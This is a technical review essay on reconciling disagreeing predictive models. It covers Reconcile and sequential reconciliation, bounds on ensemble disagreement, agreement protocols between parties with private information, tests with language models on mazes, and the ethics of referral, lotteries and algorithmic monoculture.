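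The reported statistics suggest a simpler explanation. The comparison with averaging has a t-statistic of 21.221 and a p-value of 1.35 × 10⁻⁷⁹, which in a standard t-test for two separate samples imply about 800 runs in total. This fits 700 runs of sequential reconciliation, from all seven tasks, against 100 runs of averaging, from the crime task alone. If those were the runs compared, the 0.130 mostly reflects smaller squared errors on the crime task than on the others, and is almost no evidence of which method is better.

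The same problem affects the comparison with voting, where the statistics are consistent with 700 runs for sequential reconciliation and 600 for voting. Of the two, only reconciliation's results include the low errors on the crime task. If reconciliation and averaging were equally accurate on that task, leaving it out would shrink reconciliation's advantage over voting from 0.032 to about 0.010.

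Squared error also puts voting at a disadvantage, because a vote produces a 0 or a 1 while reconciliation produces a probability. If 30% of a group default, a unanimous vote that nobody will default has a squared error of 0.30, and a prediction of 0.3 for everyone has an error of 0.21, even though both lead to the same decision at a cut-off of 0.5. This difference in format could account for all of reconciliation's remaining advantage.

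The comparisons with random choice are fairer, because both methods seem to have been tested on the same seven tasks. Both kinds of random choice have an expected error equal to the mean of the models' errors, which explains why their results are the same. Averaging the models' predictions always does at least as well. If the random methods output probabilities, averaging 12 models would match reconciliation's advantage of 0.012 as long as two models typically differed by about 0.16. A difference of that size is plausible, since reconciliation narrowed the range of predictions by as much as 0.20.

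Behzad and colleagues did not test averaged probabilities on the six yes-or-no tasks, which would have been the most useful comparison. The closest substitute is a test in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, where a variant of Reconcile usually gave more correct answers than averaging.

They also defend reconciliation on grounds other than accuracy. They describe it as a way to reach consensus, and voting as a compromise in which some models have to give way although nothing has shown that they are wrong. After reconciliation, an applicant who disputes a prediction can see the evidence that changed it, which is an advantage if both sides accept the validation data. If the lender averages the predictions instead, it can say only that the models disagreed and that it took the average.

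### Models that agree without being reconciled

Eaton and colleagues use the averaging identity in reverse. Rearranged, it reads

D = 2(B₁ + B₂) − 4B_avg,

where B₁, B₂ and B_avg are the errors of the two models and their average. If the average is barely more accurate than the models themselves, the models must nearly agree. Nobody has to build the average, since it serves only as a fixed point in the proof, and for this reason they call the technique anchoring. They use it to show when two teams that never communicate will end up with similar models.

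Their simplest case is stacking, in which a team trains k separate models and then finds the best weighted sum of their predictions. Suppose two teams do this independently, drawing their k models from the same training process. The average of their results is itself a weighted sum of all 2k models, so it can't be more accurate than the best such sum. Let R_k be the expected error from stacking k models. Substituting R_k for both B₁ and B₂, and R_2k for B_avg, gives

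expected D ≤ 4(R_k − R_2k).

The teams' disagreement is therefore limited by how much accuracy either could gain by doubling its number of models. If going from 10 models to 20 would lower the error from 0.160 to 0.158, D is at most 4 × 0.002 = 0.008 on average. The teams' predictions can differ by more than 0.2 for at most 20% of people. Eaton and colleagues prove that the factor of 4 is the best possible in general.

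The practical advice is to keep doubling k, measure the error on held-out data each time, and stop when it has nearly levelled off. The error can't fall forever, so it must level off eventually. In the worst case, though, it may take up to 2^(1/a) models before a doubling reduces the error by less than a. At a = 0.01 that is 2¹⁰⁰, far too many to train.

A flat curve doesn't mean the models are accurate. Eaton and colleagues give the example of a training process that almost always produces useless models and very rarely a perfect one. Two teams that trained small ensembles this way would agree closely and both be wrong.

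The argument extends to single models. Two neural networks with n internal units each can run side by side as one network with 2n units that outputs their average. Similarly, attaching a copy of one decision tree to every leaf of another gives a tree of twice the depth. In both cases,

D ≤ 4(R_n − R_2n + e),

where R_n is the lowest error possible at size n and e is the most by which either team's model falls short of it. The shortfall matters because nobody can guarantee that ordinary training finds nearly the best network of a given size. For large networks, experiments suggest that the gain from doubling shrinks as a power of size, with an exponent between about 0.05 and 0.5. Halving the bound, apart from e, would take a network four times as large at the upper end and about a million times as large at the lower end.

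For gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding many small ones in turn, the bound after k steps is 32τ²/k plus twice the sum of the squared search errors from both runs. Here τ is the total weight of the best combination of small models, and a search error is how far the small model chosen at a step falls short of the most useful one. The first term shrinks with more steps, but the second keeps growing unless the search errors shrink towards zero. Eaton and colleagues also analyse a variant in which the developer caps the total weight. Its bound uses an average of the search errors instead of a sum, but a low cap can reduce accuracy.

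These results explain why well-trained models of the same kind often agree. They are consistent with Lockfisch and colleagues' study of medical images, in which a larger network improved both accuracy and stability. They don't apply to the invented bank, because its housing and job models were trained by different processes on different features.

### What each route costs and guarantees

In the table, k is the number of models, and error means squared error. The guarantees for reconciliation apply to the data used to compute the patches.

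| Route | Data needed after training | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Reconcile all pairs until they agree | A validation set that grows roughly with k | Every pair disagrees on less than a share α of cases, and no model's error rises |
| Contestable model | One permanent dataset per model, growing with the logarithm of the number of challenges | Successful challenges lower the model's error, and groups in failed challenges have only a small share × gap |
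| Sequential reconciliation | A validation set for k − 1 runs | The final model has no higher error than the original model it came from, but the result depends on the order |
| ReDCal with a base model | About k times as much as for two models | The base model seldom conflicts with any other on actions, apart from near-ties |
| Averaging | None | Everyone gets one prediction, with an error no higher than the models' mean error |
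| Larger models or ensembles, trained independently | Held-out data to measure the gain from doubling | D is at most four times that gain, plus an allowance for imperfect training |

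## When the two predictors see different information

Reconcile corrects two models on the same labelled cases, using only their predictions and the outcomes. It does not account for how knowing one model's prediction could change the way the other uses its own features. This matters when each party has information that the other cannot see. A hospital may have a model that analyses scans, while a doctor has notes on the patient's mood and behaviour that are hard to encode for a computer. Privacy law, contracts or the size of the data can also prevent two organisations from pooling their records.

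One remedy is vertical federated learning, which *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026) describes as training a shared model on feature columns held by different parties. The standard techniques run the training under encryption. More simply, the parties can exchange predictions and take turns revising them.

### Agreement between ideal reasoners

Economists first studied such exchanges between ideal Bayesians, who start with the same prior probabilities and update them perfectly on the evidence they see. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two such people cannot "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's current probability for an event, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, their probabilities must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence.

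Aumann's theorem does not limit how much the two predictors must communicate before they agree. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) showed that exchanging about 1/ε² bits is enough for them to agree within ε with high probability, however much information each of them has. At ε = 0.2 that is 25 bits, ignoring constant factors.

Real forecasters do not share a correct prior, and perfect updating can be too hard to compute. Aaronson also gave a version for agents with limited computing power, but in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), Collina, Goel and colleagues point out that its computation grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε. They replace perfect reasoning with a calibration condition that a model can meet efficiently.

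### One exchange, step by step

In Collina and colleagues' protocol, cases arrive one at a time. For each patient:

1. The scan model makes a prediction from the scan.
2. The doctor sees this number and replies with a prediction that can use both the notes and the number.
3. If the two latest predictions are less than ε apart, the exchange ends and the latest one stands. Otherwise the scan model revises its prediction, then the doctor does, and so on.
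4. Both parties learn the outcome before the next patient arrives.

In the following invented example, the four kinds of patient are equally common and ε = 0.2.

| Scan | Notes | Outcome rate | Round 1: scan model | Round 2: doctor | Round 3: scan model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Worrying | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Abnormal | Reassuring | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clear | Worrying | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
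| Clear | Reassuring | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Brier score | | | 0.2275 | 0.165 | 0.165 |

The doctor never sees the scan but can tell from the model's prediction of 0.65 that it was abnormal. The doctor combines this with the notes to get the correct rate. The doctor's reply differs from the model's first prediction by 0.25, so they continue for another round, and the scan model adopts the doctor's number.

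Without an exchange, the doctor would predict 0.75 for worrying notes and 0.25 for reassuring ones. Reconcile would then leave the predictions for half of the patients unchanged, because 0.75 is within 0.2 of 0.65 and 0.25 is within 0.2 of 0.35. The better of its two final models would score 0.1875.

The example also shows that exchanging only predictions does not keep the features private. The doctor learns the result of every scan, and the scan model's owner could work out what the notes contain.

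### Conversation calibration

Collina and colleagues call their condition conversation calibration. In every round, and for every pair of numbers v and v′, the outcome must occur in a fraction v of the cases where the other party last predicted v′ and this party now predicts v.

A doctor who ignored the scan model and always replied with 0.75 or 0.25 would be calibrated in the ordinary sense, since 75% of patients with worrying notes have the outcome. But the rate is 90% among those for whom the scan model predicted 0.65 and the doctor replied 0.75, so the doctor would fail the stricter test.

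Exact pairs of numbers may seldom recur, so in practice the condition uses narrow bands of the other party's predictions. A model's owner can meet the condition by running a separate copy of a standard calibration algorithm for each round and each band of the other party's last prediction. This works for any starting model and doesn't change its first prediction.

The exchange must end for the same reason as a run of Reconcile: each round lowers the average squared error. When a party moves from the other's prediction v′ to its own prediction v, the outcome rate on those cases is v, so their error falls by (v − v′)². Wherever the exchange continues, the two numbers are at least ε apart. Let α be the share of cases on which the parties may fail to agree. While more than that share is unresolved, each round lowers the overall error by more than αε². The error starts at no more than 1, so perfectly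 calibrated parties need at most

1/(αε²)

rounds to agree on all but a share α of cases. At ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the limit is 500 rounds, or 125 if the first predictions have a Brier score of at most 0.25.

Real parties are only approximately calibrated. Allowing for this, Collina and colleagues prove a limit of 2/(αε²) rounds, which is 1,000 at these settings. This limit applies once the parties have seen on the order of 1/(α³ε⁶) past cases. That is 125 million, ignoring constant factors, the same rough figure as for two contestable models.

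For n parties, the limit is 2n/(αε²) rounds. This only requires one party to be conversation-calibrated with each of the others, and each of them with it. If the parties exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, the limit is about 1/(αε), where ε is the most either party expects to lose by following the other's recommendation.

All these limits assume that both sides meet the condition, which nobody can guarantee for a human doctor. Collina and colleagues argue that the condition is mild because any Bayesian with a correct prior meets it. If only the scan model is calibrated, each of its replies is still at least as accurate on average as the doctor's last prediction, apart from calibration error. But the doctor's next reply could undo the gain, and the exchange might never settle.

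### Agreement that loses information

A doctor who repeated the scan model's number would pass the test, because among patients for whom both numbers are 0.65, the outcome rate is 65%. The exchange would end after two rounds, and the notes would not have affected either number. Conversation calibration guarantees agreement without loss of accuracy, but it does not require either predictor to contribute its own information.

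Two people can make perfect use of their own information and still agree on a worse prediction than they could make by pooling it. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a different toss of a fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. Whatever Alice sees, Bob's toss is equally likely to match it or differ, so she predicts 1/2. Bob predicts 1/2 for the same reason, and they stop because they agree. Their Brier score is 0.25, while anyone who saw both tosses would know the outcome and score 0.

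Alice and Bob are both perfectly calibrated, even given each other's predictions. More rounds, a smaller tolerance or more data would make no difference, because Alice predicts 1/2 however her coin lands, so Bob learns nothing about it from her prediction. Averaging their predictions or correcting each pair of predictions would also fail, because the only pair that occurs is (1/2, 1/2).

The failure depends on the coins being exactly fair. If Bob's coin lands heads 60% of the time, Alice says 0.6 when she sees tails and 0.4 when she sees heads. Bob can then infer her coin from her prediction and work out the outcome. If his coin lands heads 51% of the time, she says 0.51 or 0.49, and an ideal reasoner could still infer her coin. But a protocol that sorts predictions into bands might put both numbers in the same band, and Bob could no longer tell which side she saw.

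### When agreement is as good as pooling

In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner call an estimate accurate if it is close to what the person would believe after seeing both parties' information. They prove that two Bayesians who nearly agree are also accurate if their information consists of substitutes, meaning that learning one piece is less valuable to someone who already knows the other. Two readings of the same scan are typically substitutes. The two coins are complements, the opposite of substitutes, because each is worthless alone and decisive once the other is known. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the result holds for a broad class of measures of agreement and accuracy, including squared distance.

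However, useful information often consists of complements. Suppose a scan reading rises with both disease and body size, and the doctor's notes record body size. Size alone does not predict disease, but it makes the scan much more informative. A linear formula that subtracts an allowance for size from the reading might combine the two well.

*Collaborative Prediction* covers such cases without assuming substitutes, a common prior or Bayesian reasoning. It adds two requirements.

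The first, no conversation swap regret, requires each party to use its own features. Across all the cases where the other party last predicted v′ and this party now predicts v, no model in this party's class, such as a linear function of its own features, may have a lower squared error than v. The doctor who repeated 0.65 would fail, because the notes divide those patients into groups with rates of 0.9 and 0.4.

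The second is a weak learning condition, which links the parties' own classes of models to a joint class that uses all the features. If some joint model beats the best constant prediction on a set of cases, then some model that uses only one party's features must also beat that constant on the same set, though perhaps by much less. The two-coin example violates this condition for any joint class that includes the rule "the tosses differ", because that rule predicts the outcome perfectly while no model that uses only one coin beats a constant prediction of 1/2.

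Linear functions with bounded coefficients satisfy the condition. A joint linear function is the sum of one part from each party, so if the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one part must be too. The paper shows that a joint improvement of γ implies an improvement of at least γ²/(16C²) for one party alone, where C is the largest value either part can take. With C = 1, a joint improvement of 0.1 guarantees one party an improvement of only about 0.0006, which would be hard to detect in a small dataset. The dependence on γ² cannot be improved in general, because two noisy features can be nearly useless separately but very informative together if their noise cancels out.

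The accuracy guarantee follows from the two requirements. In some round, the parties nearly agree on most cases, so neither can improve much on those predictions with its own features. A joint linear model can't do much better on any set of cases with the same prediction either, because if it could, one party could have improved there too. Later rounds cannot raise the error by much, so the final predictions are nearly as accurate as the best bounded linear function of everyone's features.

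This guarantee covers only linear functions, so it can fall short of the accuracy of full pooling. For the two fair coins, the best linear function is the constant 1/2, so always predicting 1/2 satisfies the guarantee. In the hospital table, the outcome rate is exactly linear in the two findings (0.1, plus 0.3 for an abnormal scan and 0.5 for worrying notes), so the guarantee matches the accuracy of pooled information. An exchange can also do better than the guarantee. With the biased coin, ideal reasoners reach certainty, although no linear function of the two tosses can.

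The proved rate of improvement is extremely slow in the most general setting, where an adversary may choose the cases. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the excess error after T cases shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/56). Halving the bound would take 2⁵⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, times as many cases.

The paper also gives a simpler algorithm for cases drawn at random from a fixed population. One party fits a model and sends its predictions for every training case. The other groups the cases by those predictions, fits a model to its own features within each group, and keeps the new predictions only where they are substantially better. The parties alternate until nothing changes. To score a new case, they replay the exchange using the models saved from each round. Two companies could do this with software, but a doctor could hardly reproduce the judgments they would have made in each earlier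 round.

### Why one message each is not always enough

*Collaborative Prediction* proves that going back and forth is sometimes necessary. Even when the best predictors for each party and for both together are all linear, no formula applied to the two initial predictions may match the joint predictor. An artificial task from Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, shows how later messages can help, although its best predictor is not linear. Three fair bits, b₁, b₂ and b₃, are each +1 or −1, and the probability of the outcome is

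0.5 + 0.2b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.1b₁b₂b₃.

Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The product b₁b₂ depends on whether the two bits match, as in the two-coin problem. But b₁ also shifts the probability by itself, so Bob can infer it from Alice's first message, which is 0.7 or 0.3. If she says 0.7, Bob replies with 0.85 or 0.55, from which Alice learns b₂ and can work out the exact probability. The Brier score exceeds the best possible by 0.0325 after the first message, 0.01 after the second and nothing after the third. Without hearing Alice, Bob would have said 0.5 whatever he saw, so combining their initial predictions would never reveal b₂.

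Stopping once the predictors agree would also lose information here. At ε = 0.2, Bob's reply is close enough to Alice's 0.7 to end the exchange, so b₃ is never used. Shi and colleagues run a fixed number of rounds instead. *Collaborative Prediction* does too, because different cases reach agreement in different rounds, and a guarantee that holds for each round need not hold for a set of predictions taken from different rounds.

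Exchanging only decisions loses more information. With a cut-off of 0.5, Alice's "yes" reveals b₁, but Bob answers "yes" whether his probability is 0.85 or 0.55, and later messages add nothing. The final decision differs from the best one in a quarter of cases, though most of these are close calls. Final decisions are wrong 30% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the best possible ones.

*Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (2026) studies a more limited arrangement, in which predictions pass one way along a chain. Each agent sees its own features and one number, the previous agent's prediction. The paper examines how much of the useful information remains after each step.

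### Experiments with mazes

The two protocol papers are theoretical, and the only published tests seem to be those by Shi and colleagues, who first trained small neural networks on a 30-bit version of the task above. Over five rounds, the error fell in line with the theory when the networks exchanged probabilities, but stalled when they exchanged actions.

The next experiment used six-by-six mazes in which each of two agents sees a different half of the cells. The agents exchange messages for four rounds before each move, and one wrong move ends the attempt. Trained networks solved more mazes with each round when the messages contained probabilities, but did not improve steadily when they contained actions.

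This advantage disappeared when Shi and colleagues distorted the networks' probabilities to imitate two known faults of language models, misplaced confidence and a pull towards the previous speaker's answer. In the three-bit task, suppose Bob halves his own confidence and adds all of Alice's. After Alice reports 0.7, he reports 0.725 instead of 0.55, and 0.875 instead of 0.85. If Alice interprets each report as the nearest value an undistorted Bob could have sent, she reads both as 0.85 and cannot recover b₂.

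The remedy is to learn from past cases the outcome rate for each combination of current report and previous message. If the previous message was 0.7, for example, a report of 0.725 would correspond to an outcome rate of 0.55. In the maze test with both distortions, this conversation calibration restored nearly all of the lost performance.

The results for language models are weaker. Shi and colleagues gave 30 mazes to four OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini and the nano and mini versions of GPT-5.4), with ten attempts at each maze. Three of the models did no better when their replies stated probabilities than when they stated actions, and GPT-4.1-mini did only slightly better. Correcting the stated probabilities with a calibrator fitted on 100 other mazes at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds.

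Much of that gain may come from something other than exchanging information. The route runs from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any prediction favouring up or left with equal probabilities for down and right. This rule did about as well as the calibrator on GPT-5.4-nano, and the calibrator was only slightly better on GPT-5.

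Sending more information did not help either. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano sent full written messages, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it could see the whole map. The prompt included an instruction to hurry, which may have lowered all of these success rates. None of the experiments involved a human partner or two real sets of records, such as scans and notes.

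## The disagreement that remains and what to do about it

Two models can still differ after going through the whole procedure on the same records. Reconcile allows gaps of up to ε for everyone, and gaps of any size for a fraction of people smaller than α. The 100-person example ends with a disagreement mass of zero, but model 1 gives group A a probability of 0.5 and model 2 gives it 0.4. If a lender refused everyone above 0.45, all 30 people in group A would be refused a loan under model 1 and given one under model 2.

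In practice, gaps within the tolerance are probably more common than larger ones, since nearly all of Behzad and colleagues' runs left no test case outside it. But the larger gaps can be concentrated in one group. At α = 0.05, the classifiers could disagree by more than the tolerance on every member of a community that makes up 4% of applicants, and the procedure would still count as finished.

### What closer agreement costs

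A user who wants smaller gaps can lower ε, α or both. The table shows how each change affects the worst-case limit on rounds and the amount of validation data needed for agreement on new cases, ignoring logarithms.

| Change | Limit on rounds | Validation cases |
|---|---|---|
| Halve ε | 4 times as many | 4 times as many |
| Halve α | 2 times as many | 8 times as many |
| Halve both | 8 times as many | 32 times as many |

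The classifier tests used ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05. Requiring agreement within one percentage point for 99% of people instead multiplies the limit on rounds by 2,000 and the amount of data by 50,000. Roth and colleagues say that more data can push the disputed share towards zero, but that no finite amount eliminates it.

A tolerance can also be too strict for the data. The default rate among 200 validation cases has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so 200 cases are too few to distinguish between two models that differ by two points. At ε = 0.01, Reconcile might patch one of them anyway, and the patch would mostly reflect chance.

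### Disputes that data cannot settle

The proof that two parties must agree assumes that they accept the same data, or at least the same way of sampling it. Suppose two parties want to predict reoffending, but the first counts rearrests and the second counts convictions. In the disputed group, 50% are rearrested and 30% are convicted. Model 1 predicts 0.6 for the group and model 2 predicts 0.3. On the first party's labels, model 2 is further off and Reconcile raises it to 0.5. On the second party's labels, model 2 is exactly right and Reconcile lowers model 1 to 0.3. Each party can run the procedure correctly and conclude that the other's model is worse. They first have to agree on what they are trying to predict, because patching the models cannot settle that.

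Sometimes the labels don't exist. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it refused 40% of applicants, the validation set represents only the other 60%, so the disagreement mass could be below 0.05 on that set but as high as 0.43 among all applicants. The lender can still measure disagreement about the refused applicants, but it has no outcomes with which to resolve it.

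A disputed group can also be too small to measure. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating an outcome rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 185 cases. If the group makes up one applicant in a thousand, finding that many cases requires a validation set of about 185,000 applicants. Roth and colleagues' contestable model rejects challenges on behalf of groups that are too small, even if the challenger is right.

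### The person in the last one percent

Roth and colleagues illustrate the complaint with a question adapted from Konstantin Genin. Two reconciled models agree to within one percentage point on 99% of people, but a man called Kasey is in the other 1%. He asks why he should care that the models agree about everybody else.

Roth and colleagues concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability, but they can promise that few people are in his position. An institution can therefore practically treat those few differently. It could refer them to a panel of experts, or give them the benefit of the doubt by using the more favourable prediction. Roth and colleagues only suggest these options and give no evidence of how either works.

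The workload from referral is easy to estimate. Among 200,000 applicants a year, α = 0.01 allows up to 2,000 disputed cases. At an hour each, that is roughly one full-time job, and α = 0.05 would make it five. It is harder to say whether the panel decides well. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that, when hiring, managers overrate physically attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. Since a panel that sees only the same file may just add a third opinion, referral seems most useful when the panel can get information the models didn't have, for example by telephoning Kasey's employer.

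The institution also has to refer the right people. In the 100-person example with a cut-off of 0.45, a rule that refers only people whose two predictions differ by more than ε would refer nobody, although 30 people get conflicting decisions. Referring everyone whose decision depends on which model is used would include those 30, but referrals would no longer be rare.

Giving disputed applicants the benefit of the doubt adds little loss as long as they are a small share of all applicants. Suppose 55% of them would default and either kind of mistake has a loss of 1. Lending to them instead of refusing raises the expected loss by 0.10 per disputed applicant, or 0.001 per applicant overall if 1% are disputed. Even if all of them defaulted, the increase would be only 0.01 per applicant overall.

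The rule is easy to abuse, though, if anyone may supply the second model. A rival could copy the lender's predictions for 99.5% of applicants and give the remaining 0.5% a default risk of zero. The disagreement mass would be 0.005, so with α = 0.01 Reconcile would stop before its first round, and the lender would have to approve everyone the rival had picked. The lender could require the rival's model to be about as accurate as its own on the disputed cases, but checking this takes enough similar past cases. The rule also assumes that one outcome is clearly better for Kasey. When two models disagree about surgery for a patient, neither prediction is obviously the favourable one. And when places are limited, favouring Kasey means turning someone else away.

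A third option is to make no prediction. Black, Leino and Fredrikson's selective ensembles train several models and withhold the answer when the vote is too close. With ten models, at least nine must agree if the rule requires a split that coin tosses would produce less than 5% of the time. How often the answer is withheld depends heavily on the task. In Lockfisch and colleagues' study of medical images, requiring all 50 networks to agree would have left between 1.2% and 50% of images without a diagnosis. Withholding avoids presenting an arbitrary answer as a firm one. But a loan applicant who gets no prediction still needs a decision, so withholding only works together with one of the other remedies.

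The institution could also decide at random, but this was less accurate than sequential reconciliation in Behzad and colleagues' tests. They report that Black and colleagues consider random choice wrong for many applications but think it may suit recurring low-stakes decisions, because a person who applies repeatedly then gets a mix of outcomes that reflects the models' uncertainty.

The moral case for lotteries is strongest when there isn't enough for everyone. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome's argument that a lottery respects the claims of people who end up with nothing, because each of them had a chance. This argument fits the earlier case of three applicants for one loan, whom two models rank in opposite orders. Each applicant has the same risk when averaged across the two models, so if the models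 are equally credible, a lottery costs the bank nothing.

The case for a lottery is weaker when claims are clearly unequal. Broome would still give the weaker claimant some chance, though a smaller one, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that he offers no argument for this and that fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Even on Broome's view, a lottery can be the less fair choice. If two people ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the good to the first puts each person's chance 10 points off, while tossing a coin puts it 40 points off. People may also not accept lotteries. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which users strongly disliked any randomness in automated decisions.

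### One prediction and many

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, generalize the concession about Kasey. They distinguish the classical reference class problem, which concerns one prediction about one person, from the problem "at scale", which concerns a model that makes predictions about many people.

Their example of the first is a puzzle about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, only ten paid. Ten were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if he counts as an attendee, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian, and there are no other Canadian Scouts to compare him with. (With these exact numbers Alfred must have paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make 11 payments by ten people, so someone belongs to both groups, and only Alfred does.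 If 11 people had paid, the puzzle would stand.)

The problem arises at scale when two models both match the average outcome, to within a small tolerance, on every group that anyone has thought to check, yet differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of people. Roth and Tolbert argue that arbitrariness about individuals like Alfred can't add up to arbitrariness about whole populations, because the people on whom the models disagree always form another group to check. They conclude that, given enough data, two equally well-supported models can never differ substantially about a substantial share of people.

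To show that collecting enough data is practical, they take two models with squared errors of at most 0.1 and set both ε and α to 0.05. They get 800 rounds and 34,000 cases, but these figures leave out constant factors. With the constants of the 2023 theorem, the limit is 25,600 rounds, and the sample-size bound for an added error of 0.05 is about a billion cases. Runs that stop early need far fewer cases, so collecting enough data may well be practical, but the quoted figures don't establish this.

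The argument about models is sound, but Roth and Tolbert go further in their practical conclusion and say that a hospital with a reconciliation procedure need never choose between equally good models that recommend substantially different actions. Group A is a counterexample whenever the cut-off lies between 0.4 and 0.5. The procedure also settles only the disagreements that somebody raises, so two hospitals that each reconcile their own pair of models may still disagree with each other until they compare results.

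Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Roth and Tolbert, but two philosophers have challenged ideas close to theirs. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises the common claim that if a risk score is calibrated within each race or sex, it means the same thing for members of every group. People belong to many groups at once, and Hu argues that the groups somebody happened to check have no special status. The invented bank's housing model, for instance, is calibrated for renters as a whole but not for renters in old jobs. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because for any other predictor one can define a group of the people it gets wrong.

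Reconcile adds to the list groups that nobody would have thought of, which partly answers the complaint that the choice of groups is arbitrary. It doesn't determine which group is the right one for Kasey, and Roth and Tolbert don't claim that it does. They also reject the suggestion that deep neural networks avoid this problem by learning from very detailed data, because equally accurate networks often disagree.

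### Agreement and truth

The other philosophical challenge is whether there is a correct probability for the models to get wrong. In Roth and colleagues' rain example, a forecaster who always announces 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whether each day has a one-half probability of rain or God chose the wet days at random in advance. In the second case, each day's probability of rain is already 0 or 1, so every forecast is off by 0.5.

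If someone had the list, Reconcile would correct the forecaster's predictions in two rounds, raising them to 1 on the listed days and lowering them to 0 on the others. But Roth and colleagues note that if God chose the days at random, then with probability one no computer program can generate the list. Comparing computer programs' forecasts would therefore never produce this correction, and the programs could agree on one half forever even though every true probability is 0 or 1.

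Roth and colleagues accept this and claim to guarantee only agreement, not truth. They add that each patch moves the predictions closer to the truth because it lowers the error. This is true on average across the patched cases, but it can fail for particular people, as it did for the hospital's minority patients.

Dawid also regards individual risk as deeply problematic but thinks people can use the concept in practice if they know its pitfalls. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and argues that no probability exists apart from a method of prediction. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that her risk of breast cancer was 87%, the number depended on their choice to describe her as a woman with a certain gene mutation and on the table they used. According to Höltgen, this makes the reference class problem "not actually a problem". Different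 methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, and the user should pick one that is calibrated on the sets that matter to the decision.

On this view, there is no hidden truth that two agreeing models could both get wrong, but relying on them can still cost a lender money. Suppose both models give a 0.55 risk of default to each of 100 borrowers, half with loans of $1,000 and half with loans of $10,000. The small loans default at a rate of 30% and the large ones at 80%. The models correctly predict 55 defaults, but they imply losses of $302,500 when the actual losses are $415,000. Reconcile would change nothing, because the models agree. The lender can find the error by comparing predicted and actual default rates for each loan size, whatever it believes about the nature of probability.

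Höltgen's answer suits lenders better than it suits Kasey, because a lender makes thousands of similar decisions and cares about the total. Höltgen acknowledges that for a few serious decisions, such as the choice of a cancer treatment, we can't expect predictions to be calibrated on so small a set.

### When every lender gives the same answer

Disagreement between models can benefit the person they assess. Suppose one bank uses the housing model, another uses the job model, and each refuses anyone whose prediction is above 0.5. Only renters in new jobs, a quarter of all applicants, are refused by both. If the banks reconcile their models and the ties break so that every disputed prediction ends above 0.5, both banks refuse three quarters of applicants. In the disputed half, 45% would have repaid. These people, 22.5% of all applicants, could have borrowed from one of the banks before the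 reconciliation and now can't borrow from either.

Critics call this situation algorithmic monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan defend it against the charge that it shuts more people out. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates go without one, however many algorithms the employers use. For example, if two employers rank three candidates at random and each hires one, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out, whether or not the employers share a ranking. They grant that with a fixed cut-off, a shared model leaves more people with nothing, but reply that this comparison assumes there are more jobs when employers use different models.

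That reply fits hiring better than lending, where the number of loans can depend on how many applicants pass. But the disputed loans lose money on average, because 55% of the borrowers default. The people who no longer get loans after reconciliation had been getting them only because each bank was mistaken about some of them. When the models are right about the risk, the objection is to the cut-off.

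It has more force when the models share an error. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) look for several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person, which is almost the opposite of Reconcile's aim. If a model trained on one random sample misjudges someone with probability 0.2, five models trained on separate samples all misjudge that person with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. But models trained on one shared sample may all fail the same person. If a group of qualified people makes up 0.1% of the population, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on it may then reject them. Retraining with fresh randomness can help when the error comes from chance in training, but not when the data are missing. Reconciliation has the same weakness, because a group absent from the validation set still receives patches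 computed from other cases.

Reconciliation reduces the number of opinions in the market when institutions reconcile with each other, or with the same rival on the same data, but not when a bank reconciles two of its own candidate models. Even when institutions do end up with a shared model, it can do well if it pools everyone's information. Hedden and Raghavan simulated employers choosing among 1,000 candidates using noisy estimates of their quality. The employers made the best hires when they shared one ranking based on the average of all their estimates. Separate rankings did almost as well, and a shared ranking based on a single estimate did worst. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such pooling is always practical, because somebody has to pay to collect all the information.

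Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to a shared model is that it explores too little. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each taking whichever had the better record so far. When everyone saw all past results, an unlucky early run for the better option could lead them all to avoid it. Groups that didn't share results with each other identified the better option more often.

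Reconciled lenders face a similar risk. If they all refuse the same applicants, no lender observes whether those people would have repaid, and future validation sets will lack the outcomes needed to correct the shared model. Approving applicants the models disagree about would provide some of the missing outcomes. Where the models agree on refusal, lenders could observe repayment only by approving a few applicants they expect to lose money on.
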